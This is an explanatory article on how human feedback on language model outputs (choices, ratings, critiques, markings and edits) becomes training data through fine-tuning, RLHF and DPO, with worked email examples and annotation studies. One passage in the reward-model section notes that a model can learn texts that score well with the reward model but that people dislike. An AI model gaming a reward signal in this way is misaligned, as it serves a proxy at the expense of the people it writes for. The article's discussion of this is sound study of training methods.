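# Forms of Human Feedback on Language Model Outputs: Choosing, Critiquing and Editing

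## The forms of feedback and how they become training data

Human feedback on a language model's outputs is any reaction to a generated text that developers can record and use to improve the model. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is first trained on vast amounts of internet text, which makes it good at continuing a document but poor at answering a request, so developers add further training stages, called post-training. People's judgments of the model's answers are a main input to these stages. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In standard RLHF, a person sees two answers and picks the better one.

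Besides choosing between outputs, a dissatisfied person can score them, comment on them in words or correct them. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, covers all of these forms. It describes simple formats as easier to collect and train on but less informative.

### Six reactions to one email

Suppose a user asks for an email telling a client that a delivery will be a week late. The user wants four friendly lines, but the draft fills a page and opens with "We regret to inform you".

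| Form | What the user does | What the developers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks the better of two or more drafts | The winner and the losers |
| Ranking | Puts several drafts in order | The order |
| Rating | Gives this one draft a thumbs down, or two stars out of five | A score for one text |
| Critique | Writes "too long and too stiff" | A statement in words of what is good or bad |
| Marking | Highlights the opening sentence as bad, without replacing it | The place of the fault |
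| Edit | Deletes two paragraphs and rewrites the opening | A second text, closer to what the user wanted |

Choices and ratings are easy to mix up because both are often recorded as whole numbers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common scale for choices that runs from 1 (draft A is much better) through 3 (a tie) to 5 (draft B is much better). A star rating also runs from 1 to 5, but it judges a single draft. Some early work used an eight-point scale for choices, which rules out ties, but training used only which draft won. The winning draft may still be bad, since the user has to pick one even if both open with "We regret to inform you".

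A translation example in *Bridging the Gap* shows the difference between a rating and a marking. A system translates the Portuguese for "the best food in the world is Portuguese" as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A rater might give this a score of 0.7, which doesn't reveal that the meaning is reversed. A professional translator would mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. Markings often include the type of error, as these do.

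Translation researchers call an edit to a machine's output a post-edit. An edit is ungrounded when the user adds something the model could not have known from its input, such as "sorry again about the mix-up in March" in an email. The addition makes the email better, but a model trained on such edits may learn to invent details.

### From a reaction to a changed model

A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The most direct way to adjust them is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to reproduce given responses. For example, the developer supplies a request for an email together with a good email, and training makes that email more probable, one piece of text at a time. User edits suit this method well because they provide the better email. Ratings can also be used if the developer keeps only the drafts that people approved.

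*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised fine-tuning as imitation, in which the model copies good summaries, for example, without anyone defining what makes them good. RLHF instead tries to infer the aim behind people's judgments. It assumes that a numerical score can express that aim and that a model can learn to predict the score.

Developers train the predictor, called a reward model, on human judgments so that it can score responses. They typically start from a language model, show it many human choices, and adjust it until it tends to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The main model then generates new emails, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model's weights towards the emails that scored well. A reward model is useful because it can score drafts that no person has read, but its scores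 on unfamiliar drafts can be wrong, as Chaudhari and colleagues stress. The main model may then learn to produce texts that score well but that people dislike.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, labelled as better and worse. Training increases the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against the model's starting probabilities. DPO is simpler than RLHF with a reward model and takes less compute, which made it popular from late 2023. Lambert notes that, as an odd side effect, the probability of both responses can fall, as long as the worse one falls further, and that it is unclear which other texts become more likely as a result.

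A choice between two drafts is already a preference pair. A developer can turn ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated draft with a lower-rated one for the same prompt. Some algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, train on individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without pairing them.

The source of the two texts matters. On-policy data is text that the model being trained would be likely to produce. Models have different tendencies, and a preference between two texts that this model would never write does little to correct the tendencies it has. Lambert considers on-policy data particularly important for RLHF, though he acknowledges that public documentation is limited.

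*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses a writing assistant that drafts emails, and shows that one edited draft can be used in three kinds of training. The edited email can be a target for supervised fine-tuning. It can also form a preference pair with the model's original draft. The size of the change, measured as an edit distance (roughly, the number of small insertions, deletions and replacements between the two versions), can serve as a penalty for reinforcement learning. Because the preferred email in the pair comes from the user, it may be very different from anything the model would write.

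The best use of an edit depends partly on how thoroughly the user edits. Someone in a hurry may fix the opening of an email and leave the rest stiff. Training the model to imitate that email also teaches it the stiffness, but the preference pair remains correct because the edited email is still better than the draft. Unedited drafts are harder to interpret. Misra and colleagues assign them a cost of zero, which is reasonable if the user sent the email unchanged but wrong if the user gave up and wrote another one elsewhere.

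Markings need an extra step, since a highlight contains no better wording. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in a response and ticked reasons. The model that wrote the response then rewrote the disliked passages one after another, and each version formed a preference pair with the version before it. Annotators disliked 4.7 passages per response on average, so one response yielded several pairs. Because the model wrote both versions in each pair, the better one also had a fair chance of being text the model could learn to produce.

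Critiques also usually become training data indirectly. A critique such as "too long and too stiff" doesn't supply a better email, so the model uses it to revise its draft, and the developer trains on the revision. This only works if the revision does what the critique asked. Annotators in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) checked this, and one of their labels was for revisions that ignored the feedback completely.

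People can also do the revising. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA collected critiques from one group of annotators and had separate groups edit the responses based on those critiques. They trained one model to write critiques like the human ones and another to make the edits. A critique can also be used without any training. Someone, or the model itself, turns it into a written rule, such as "keep client emails under 100 words", and adds it to the prompt, the text that the model receives as input.

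### Steering a conversation and training a model

When the user types "too long and too stiff," the model writes a shorter email because the complaint is now part of its input. Its weights don't change. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts feedback in words by how long its effect lasts. A message that points out an error redirects one episode. A judgment that response A beats response B changes the weights once it becomes a preference pair in training, so it affects every later conversation. The same sentence can have either effect, depending on when and how a system uses it.

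A change to the prompt for later conversations falls between these. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, which apply to new conversations until the user changes, disables or removes them, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT can also carry preferences over from past chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat neither creates nor updates these memories, and that a separate setting controls whether the company may train on a personal account's chats.

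Systems of this kind have to decide which reactions to keep. If a user who normally wants concise answers writes "be detailed this time", the coding assistant in *TellOnce* (2026) follows the request for the current task and leaves the stored preference unchanged. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a model that receives a critique writes general guidelines for later use in a file named after the type of task rather than the single case, so everything it learns is stored as ordinary text. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored corrections as when–then rules about customers' behaviour, and the rules still helped when a different model read them.

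Unlike a follow-up message, a thumbs down usually does nothing for the email at hand, but it may contribute to a future model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company does not train on data from its commercial products by default, but that when a user gives a thumbs up or down, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. Neither page says how much any rating has changed a model.

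### Users and annotators

The person with the late delivery is a user, who wants the output for their own purposes. An annotator is someone who is paid to give feedback. Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, reviewed 70 papers in which people select, edit or co-write generated text to produce a finished text. Training a model on what they did is optional. Misra and colleagues see an advantage in feedback from users, because users have a stake in the result, so their edits should be of reasonable quality, and nobody has to pay for them.

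Annotators do what the instructions and the pay encourage. The annotators for *HelpSteer3* wrote critiques of two to ten sentences, each beginning with a fixed phrase about how helpful the response was. Many early editors ignored these critiques and made the changes they thought were needed. Their edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques lengthened the same responses by about 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that the editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing. When a user deletes two paragraphs of an email, it is more likely because they didn't want them.

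Annotation also combines several people's preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a companion dataset of choices, required three to five annotators per pair, averaged the three scores that agreed most, and rounded the result. This filters out mistakes, but also the unusual preferences that an individual user's feedback would preserve. Annotation is expensive too. Lambert treats a contract of roughly $500,000 as small. According to Lambert, models now write most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, but leading developers still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

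### What studies measure

Time is the obvious measure of effort. CH-Wang and colleagues logged how long annotators spent on each item and dropped outliers to limit the influence of breaks. Most of that time may go on reading, which every form of feedback requires, so the difference in time between choosing and editing depends on how long and difficult the text is. Keystroke counts isolate the typing but leave out time spent thinking about a sentence. With NASA-TLX, a questionnaire originally developed by NASA, people rate their workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. These ratings can show that a task was unpleasant even if it was quick.

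Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same judgment, corrected for chance. Two annotators who choose between drafts by tossing coins will agree about half the time. If real annotators agree on 75% of such pairs, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa, the usual statistic, is 0.5. CH-Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47 for choices between long responses. Agreement on the exact passages people marked was negligible, but annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so two people who highlighted different sentences may still accept each other's complaints.

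To test whether the feedback is useful, researchers train copies of one model on different kinds of feedback and compare the answers. Either people or an LLM judge, which is a language model, decide which of two responses is better. CH-Wang and colleagues used both, with 263 comparisons by people and 2,898 by a model, and converted the wins into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. The two sets of scores put seven models in almost the same order, which is some evidence that the cheaper LLM judge can be trusted, at least on this task.

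Studies of feedback differ in what they can show. Theoretical studies can prove what a form of feedback reveals about a person's wishes, but only if the person behaves as the studies assume. Annotation experiments compare annotators' effort and agreement on the same texts, but the annotators had no use for those texts. Training experiments measure the resulting model, but only for the models and tasks tested. CH-Wang and colleagues worked with a small model of eight billion weights and do not know whether their method would improve the strongest models.

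In user studies, researchers usually watch a small number of people work on a task for an hour or two. Interviews add people's reasons, as far as they know them. Cheng and colleagues had 16 people try mock-ups with "AI" summaries that the researchers had written beforehand, so that the flaws of a particular model wouldn't interfere. The aim was to understand what people need from each way of working, not to find the best one. Surveys reach more people but still depend on what they remember and admit. Chat logs record what users did unprompted but not why, and a user who left in frustration can look the same as one who left satisfied. Records from deployed products cover the most people, in situations with real stakes, but the company decides what to log and publish.

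## Theory: what a choice, a critique and an edit each reveal

### The score behind a choice

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the bigger the gap between two rewards, the more reliably people pick the better response:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

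The sigmoid function σ turns the gap into a probability. Suppose one draft of the late-delivery email has a reward of 2 and another has 1. The gap is 1, so people should pick the first draft 73% of the time. With a gap of 3 they would pick it 95% of the time, and with no gap 50%. To train a reward model, developers search for the rewards that make the choices in their data most probable.

Adding 100 to both rewards gives 102 and 101. The gap is still 1, so people still pick the first draft 73% of the time. The same is true of −98 and −99. More data can't distinguish these cases because choices identify only differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. A choice therefore never shows that either response is acceptable, and a ranking can order five responses when none of them is good enough. The added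 constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, since people compare only responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives an email a 5 and a poem a 3, the email isn't necessarily better.

A choice also doesn't show why one response won. In the simplest reward model that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, and only features that differ between the two responses affect the probability that one is chosen over the other. If neither response apologizes, the choice reveals nothing about apologies. If the responses differ in length, tone and layout, all three of the winner's features get some of the credit. With enough choices between different pairs, developers can work out which feature mattered to most people, but a single user rarely makes that many.

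### Eight possible emails

A small example shows how to measure what each form reveals. Suppose the user wants an email that is short or long, formal or casual, and with or without a source for the new delivery date, such as a link to the carrier's tracking page. That makes eight possible targets, which the developer initially considers equally likely. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides one bit, so identifying the target takes 3 bits.

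Draft A is long, formal and unsourced. Draft B is short, casual and unsourced. The user picks the draft that matches more of their wishes and breaks ties at random. Since neither draft has a source, only length and tone can affect the choice:

| What the user wants | Matches with A | Matches with B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and casual | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Short and formal | 1 | 1 | 50% |
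| Long and casual | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Long and formal | 2 | 0 | 0% |

If the user picks B, the chance that they want a short and casual email rises from 25% to 50%. The two mixed combinations stay at 25% each, and "long and formal" falls to zero. This reduces the uncertainty about length and tone from 2 bits to 1.5. The two options for the source remain equally likely, so the choice yields 0.5 bits in total, and the chance that B is exactly the email the user wants is one in four.

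The critique "too long" about draft A rules out the four long targets and yields 1 bit. A complete edit, in which the user changes everything they want changed, yields all 3 bits.

A choice reveals more if the two drafts differ in only one feature. If they differed only in length, for example, the choice would yield 1 bit, the most that a choice between two drafts can yield on average. Three such choices would identify the target. But designing these pairs requires a list of the features that matter, which nobody has for real emails.

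A partial edit can leave the developer worse off than no edit. Suppose the user wants a short, casual email with a source but is in a hurry, so they cut draft A to four lines and change nothing else. The result is a short, formal email with no source. If the developer treats the untouched text as approved, the edit seems to yield 3 bits and identify a single target, but that target has the wrong tone and lacks the source. The true target had a one-in-eight chance before the edit and has none afterwards.

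A more careful developer concludes only that the edited version is better than draft A, which is correct. The two differ only in length, so the edit, read this way, gives 1 bit of information, the same as the critique "too long".

Still, untouched text is some evidence of approval. If users fix half of all faults, an untouched feature has a 67% chance of being what they want, up from 50%, and the shortened email gives about 1.16 bits of information. If they fix 90% of faults, the chance is 91%. How much an edit reveals therefore depends on how thorough the user is, which the edit itself doesn't show.

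Users are especially likely to overlook what is missing, such as a source. *For the record*, a review of voice-based note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to catch, because they have to notice something that isn't there.

### Treating every reaction as a choice

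*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the logic of choices to most other ways people react to a robot. For example, someone who switches a robot off has picked an option, since they could have let it carry on. The theory requires a set of options and a translation of each option into something the robot might do, which the paper calls a grounding. The probability that a person picks an option is then proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

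Jeon and colleagues write about robots' movements, but their scheme carries over to text:

| Reaction | Options the person chose from | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The two drafts | The winner is at least as good as the loser |
| Thumbs down | Thumbs up or thumbs down | The draft is worse than the one the user expected |
| Critique | Everything the user might have said | Texts that fit this critique are better on average than texts that fit another |
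| Edit, as an improvement | The draft and the edited version | The edited version is at least as good as the draft |
| Edit, as a demonstration | Every text the user could have written | The edited version is at least as good as any other text |

An edit appears twice because the set of options is open to interpretation. Reading the edit as an improvement leads to the careful conclusion about the shortened email, while reading it as a demonstration means assuming that the user considered every possible email and chose the best.

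The entry for thumbs down reflects studies in which people rewarded and punished robots relative to their own expectations. If expectations rise as models improve, an email that would once have received a thumbs up may receive a thumbs down, so ratings may not have the fixed zero point that choices lack.

A common formula for the different forms of feedback lets a system combine several reactions by multiplying their probabilities, and work out which form to request next, given the effort each takes the person. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. In the email example, a complete edit reveals as much as three well-designed choices, so it is worth requesting only if it takes the user less than three times the effort of one choice.

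A person's decision to use one form of feedback rather than another is also evidence. Someone who turns a robot off could have corrected it instead, so a small correction probably would not have fixed what it was doing. The same inference seems reasonable when a user deletes a draft they could have edited.

The theory has to guess which alternatives a user had in mind, because nobody observes them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong rewards. More generally, if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer worse rewards than a designer would have written by hand. Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the reactions are independent once the reward is known, which is doubtful when one user both critiques and edits a draft. A user who overlooks the missing source in the critique will probably overlook it in the edit too. Jeon and colleagues don't expect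 the scheme to fit every type of feedback.

### Critiques depend on an interpreter

Researchers have a standard formula for the probability of each choice given what the person wants, but no agreed equivalent for critiques. Such a formula would need to assign a probability to every sentence a user might write and include a rule for which texts fit each sentence.

Even "too long" can be interpreted in several ways. A literal interpreter concludes only that the user wants a short email, which gives 1 bit. A second interpreter might assume that users mention one fault at random. "Too long" is then more likely to come from someone with no other complaints, so the short, formal, unsourced email becomes the most likely target, at 43%, and the critique yields about 1.12 bits. A third interpreter might assume that users mention every fault, and so take the user's silence about tone and source as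 approval. The critique then yields 3 bits. If the user also wanted a source but didn't say so, this interpreter makes the same mistake as the developer who took untouched text as approved.

Reading feedback literally can also miss what a person meant. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it perfectly, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said that. People constantly rely on listeners to make such inferences. Developers lose information if they ignore these inferences, but if they infer too much, they add things the person never meant.

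*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming a formula for critiques because language feedback is hard to model accurately. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task, each written as text. A "hypothesis verifier" compares each hypothesis with the feedback and returns zero if the two are consistent and a penalty otherwise. A zero doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true, only that the feedback so far hasn't contradicted it. If the feedback on draft A were "too long", a literal verifier would penalize the four long targets and keep the four short ones.

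With a suitable verifier, rich feedback can make learning exponentially faster. Xu and colleagues consider a maths problem whose solution has L steps, with S possibilities for each. They measure difficulty by, roughly, how many attempts can still leave the learner uncertain about the reward of the next one:

| Feedback on an attempt | Closest form | Difficulty grows with | 5 steps, 10 possibilities each |
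|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | Rating | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | Marking | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | Partial edit | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | Complete edit | Constant | 1 |

The last column ignores constant factors. This maths problem has one solution and gives no reward for a near miss. The differences between the forms of feedback are probably much smaller for emails, since an email can be good in many ways and is still useful when it is nearly right. The order of the forms is more likely to carry over to emails than the size of the differences.

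Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from words is no harder than learning from rewards, as long as the verifier can use the feedback to distinguish hypotheses that imply different rewards. Their guarantees require that the true hypothesis is among those considered and that, on average, no other hypothesis fits the feedback better. Interpreting "too long" as "too long but otherwise perfect" violates the second requirement whenever users leave other faults unmentioned.

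In practice, the interpreter is usually a language model. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose several hypotheses consistent with the feedback and use them to select moves. The method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning at the games Battleship and Minesweeper. But haste or politeness can distort a person's feedback and not a game's, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model interprets people. Xu and colleagues also consider it uncertain whether current models can propose plausible hypotheses from past interactions.

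### One edit as a demonstration, a preference and a cost

An edit needs less interpretation than a critique because it contains the new wording, but the developer still has to decide what to infer from that wording. Misra and colleagues work out the consequences of three interpretations. In their setup, a starting model π₀ receives a request x and writes a draft y, which the user turns into y′ with probability q(y′ | x, y). If the user changes nothing, y′ is the same as y. The developer then trains a new model, π, on a collection of these records of x, y and y′.

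If the edited text is a demonstration, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning and maximizes the average of

log π(y′ | x)

which makes the edited texts as probable as possible. If the edit expresses a preference, the developer uses DPO and maximizes the average of

log σ( β log[π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but the reward of a text is now how much more probable training has made it, multiplied by a constant β. The objective widens the reward gap between the edited version and the draft.

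If the edit is a cost, the developer first trains a function to predict how much editing a draft will need. Reinforcement learning then minimizes the average of

f(x, y) + β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over drafts y that the new model writes. The second term keeps the model close to its starting point. For f, Misra and colleagues take the highest cost that any prediction function consistent with the data would assign to the draft. This pessimism stops the model from exploiting unfamiliar drafts that only seem cheap.

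To prove anything about these methods, they need assumptions about how people edit. They define an ideal model, π⋆, as the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards drafts that need little editing. Formally, π⋆(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(−c(x, y)/β), where c(x, y) is the expected edit cost. Their balance equation then says how the user behaves:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π⋆(y′ | x) / π⋆(y | x)

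For example, if the ideal model is three times as likely to write a certain friendly email as a certain stiff one, the user must be three times as likely to turn the stiff email into the friendly one as to do the reverse. Users can therefore make an email worse, but they must be proportionally more likely to make the opposite edit. Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of turning it straight into the best possible response, where γ is higher for a more thorough user.

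The balance equation leads back to Bradley-Terry. Suppose the developer finds two versions of an email, y and y′, without knowing which came first. Either the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. Leaving out x for brevity, the probability that y′ is the edited version is

π₀(y) q(y′ | y) / [π₀(y) q(y′ | y) + π₀(y′) q(y | y′)]

The balance equation makes it possible to replace q(y′ | y) with π⋆(y′) and q(y | y′) with π⋆(y). After substituting the definition of π⋆, the starting model cancels out and leaves

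P(y′ over y) = σ( (c(y) − c(y′)) / β )

So the edits behave like choices in which the reward is the negative edit cost divided by β. If β = 0.1 and two versions have expected edit costs of 0.5 and 0.3, the one that needs less editing is preferred 88% of the time. This equivalence justifies using DPO on edits even though a user wrote one side of each pair, whereas in standard preference data the model generates both.

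### What the bounds predict

Misra and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far each method falls short of the ideal model. For supervised fine-tuning, part of this bound doesn't shrink however much data the developer collects, because the model is imitating texts that users only partly fixed. That part grows with the distance between the starting model and the ideal one, multiplied by (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, for example, a tenth of that distance remains in the bound.

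The bound for DPO has no such floor and doesn't involve γ, but DPO may need much more data if the existing pairs poorly represent the texts that other candidate models would write. The cost method doesn't need the balance equation. It works best when edit cost depends on the draft in a simple way and the starting model already writes near-ideal drafts fairly often. For all three methods, halving the error that comes from limited data takes about four times as many edits.

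Since a developer rarely knows which of these conditions hold, Misra and colleagues propose two ways of combining the methods. Early ensembling trains one model on the demonstration and preference objectives together. Late ensembling trains several models separately and uses users' edits to choose between them after deployment. For each request, an algorithm picks the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, adjusted to favor models it has rarely tried. The algorithm adapts quickly because it doesn't change any weights.

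They tested these methods on writing emails and summarizing articles, with a language model playing the user. For each of four kinds of article, this simulated user had a list of preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". The assistant, a Llama model with eight billion weights, saw neither the preferences nor the kind of article. They trained it on 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries. A "strong" user edited for every preference, while a "weak" user edited for a random subset, like someone who only makes small changes. The final test always used a strong user and covered 200 requests.

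The table gives the average edit cost in that test. A cost of 1 means the user made as many word changes as the draft had words, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
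| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Supervised fine-tuning performed as predicted. On summaries, it nearly halved the cost when trained on thorough edits but barely helped when trained on partial ones. DPO outperformed it on partial edits in both tasks. But the theory doesn't explain why DPO did worse than no training on a thorough user's summaries. DPO and the early ensemble also tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the repetitions before measuring anything.

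The early ensemble was by far the best method for summaries but useless for emails when it learned from a weak user. The late ensemble wasn't the best method in any column, but it never did very badly. Its largest gap to the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the early ensemble, 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.87 for DPO. The difference between the two ensembles is too small to matter. The overall pattern held when a different language model played the user in the test.

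Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost method because the pessimistic cost function is impractical to compute. They therefore compared two of the three uses of an edit, and used cost only to select and score models. They also didn't run a human study.

### How real editors differ

The balance equation is hard to test directly, because researchers would have to give users both versions of many texts and count the edits in each direction. The one worked example of a user who satisfies it gives little reason to think real editors do. This user replaces a draft with either the best response or a random one, with probabilities that don't depend on the draft, whereas real editors keep much of what they are given.

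The equation also assumes that all edits move the text towards one ideal. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinicians' edits to AI-drafted medical notes, separates edits that would improve the notes for everyone from personal ones, such as turning prose into bullet points. If half the doctors in a clinic prefer prose and half prefer bullet points, their pooled edits imply an ideal model with no preference, though every doctor has one. Personal edits aren't easy to filter out. Nurse practitioners classified 25 edits as general or personal, three to each edit, and all three agreed on only 16. Clinicians also make ungrounded edits, which result in notes that even an ideal model could not have written.

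Treating edit distance as a penalty assumes that worse drafts get more editing. The evidence for this is weak. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. Paragraphs of higher perceived quality were edited less, but the correlation was only −0.31, so perceived quality accounts for about a tenth of the variation in edit distance. Writers may make many small improvements to a good paragraph and see little point in polishing a bad one.

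Edit distance is a better measure of effort than of quality. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) found that Levenshtein distance, the type of measure Misra and colleagues used, correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with editing time. A compression-based measure reached 0.81 when it also used a text containing expert knowledge. A developer who wants to save users time could therefore replace Levenshtein distance with a measure that tracks editing time more closely, without changing the rest of the theory.

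The simulated users are another weakness. Jeong and colleagues object that the experimental setup, which Misra and colleagues adopted from earlier work, relies entirely on simulated edits that aren't informed by how real users edit. *Beemo* (2024) collects machine-generated texts with edits by both human experts and language models, which gives some idea of the difference. The language models edited less consistently than the experts and tended to shorten the texts, while the experts' versions were generally longer. An assistant that learns from simulated edits could therefore learn to omit things real users would have kept.

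## Annotation experiments: the time, agreement and workload of each form

In the email example, a complete edit was worth requesting only if it took less than three times the effort of one choice. Annotation experiments measure that effort. The most detailed comparison of marking and editing comes from translation, where people post-edited machine output long before chatbots existed.

### Marking and correcting translations

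Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, recruited ten native German speakers, most of them translation students, to review machine translations of English TED talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, then marked the wrong words in another 100. For a final 100, they chose whether to correct or mark each sentence. They also saw 15 extra sentences repeatedly, which showed how consistent they were.

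Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, and 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes. After allowing for differences between people, talks and sentence lengths, correcting took 42 seconds longer. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which is more than their figures support. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may have made marking look a little faster than it is.

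| | Correcting | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Agreement with one's own earlier work | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Sentences left untouched | 0.29% | 26.20% |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. To compare the two forms on one scale, the researchers calculated the share of each sentence that a person had marked or changed. The figures therefore measure agreement on how much of a sentence was wrong. Two annotators who each marked two words out of ten would count as agreeing even if they had picked different words.

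Differences in taste can't fully explain the low agreement on markings, because annotators were also less consistent with themselves when marking. A possible reason is that annotators can stop correcting once the sentence reads well, whereas it is much less clear how many words to mark when they are in the wrong order.

When annotators could choose, they marked 61.9% of the sentences. Yet 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though the pay was fixed and marking therefore earned them more per hour. The rule they mentioned most often was to correct a sentence if it needed extra words or a different word order, and to mark it if individual words were wrong, which saved them from looking up replacements. But on the repeated sentences, they agreed no better than chance about which form to use. Their choices would therefore have given a developer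 little basis for deciding which form to offer each person at a given moment.

### Over-editing, inherited errors and omissions

Annotators changed more than twice as many words in the set of translations they corrected as they marked in the other set, although the two sets were of similar quality. They left only 3 sentences untouched when correcting, compared with 273 when marking. The gap comes partly from faults that nobody could mark and partly from over-editing, which means changing text that was already accurate and fluent.

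For example, the system translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". The editor replaced "dicker" with "dichten", the right word for a dense forest, but also changed "Es war" ("It was"), which was already good, to the wordier "Es handelte sich um". A developer who measures edit distance would count both changes as errors. The same translation system looks much worse if people correct its output than if they mark it.

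Editors also let errors through. One talk mentioned a program called "cadnano", which the system turned into "Caboano", and the wrong name remained after correction. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on. Editors miss such errors because the sentence still reads well and other faults attract their attention. If the developer then uses the text for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns "Caboano" from a text that a person has supposedly approved. The theory section described the same problem with partial edits, but these annotators were trying to fix everything.

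Neither form helps if the annotator lacks context. In one case, the system translated "I am a nomadic artist" with the masculine "Künstler", while the independent translation used the feminine "Künstlerin". The annotators had only the text, so they couldn't tell who was speaking.

Markings also cannot record a missing word, because there is nothing to highlight. The translation of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife" left out "ordinarily", and the annotator had no way to mark the omission. The participants asked for a way to mark missing words and wrong word order.

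Later tools let annotators mark missing words, for example with the special omission tag in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). The difficulty with omissions is therefore a weakness of the interface more than of marking itself. Markings also depend heavily on who makes them. In the same study, one group of annotators marked 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00, using the same method on the same texts.

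Interfaces can also change how much people edit. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators who saw possible errors highlighted while post-editing with others who saw no highlights. With highlights, those working from English into Italian edited more than twice as much, while those working into Dutch edited about a third less. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as negated statements and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these, though most of them said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Highlights therefore seem to reduce inherited errors, at the risk of more over-editing for some groups.

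### What the translation system learned

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained copies of the translation system on about 1,000 sentences with either corrections or markings. They used the corrected sentences for supervised fine-tuning. Training on the markings made the unmarked words more probable and the marked words less probable. The table shows how many edits per 100 words it would take to turn each system's output into an independent human translation, so lower is better.

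| Training data | Edits needed per 100 words |
|---|---|
| None (the original system) | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
| All markings | 57.4 |
| Randomly placed markings | 58.1 |

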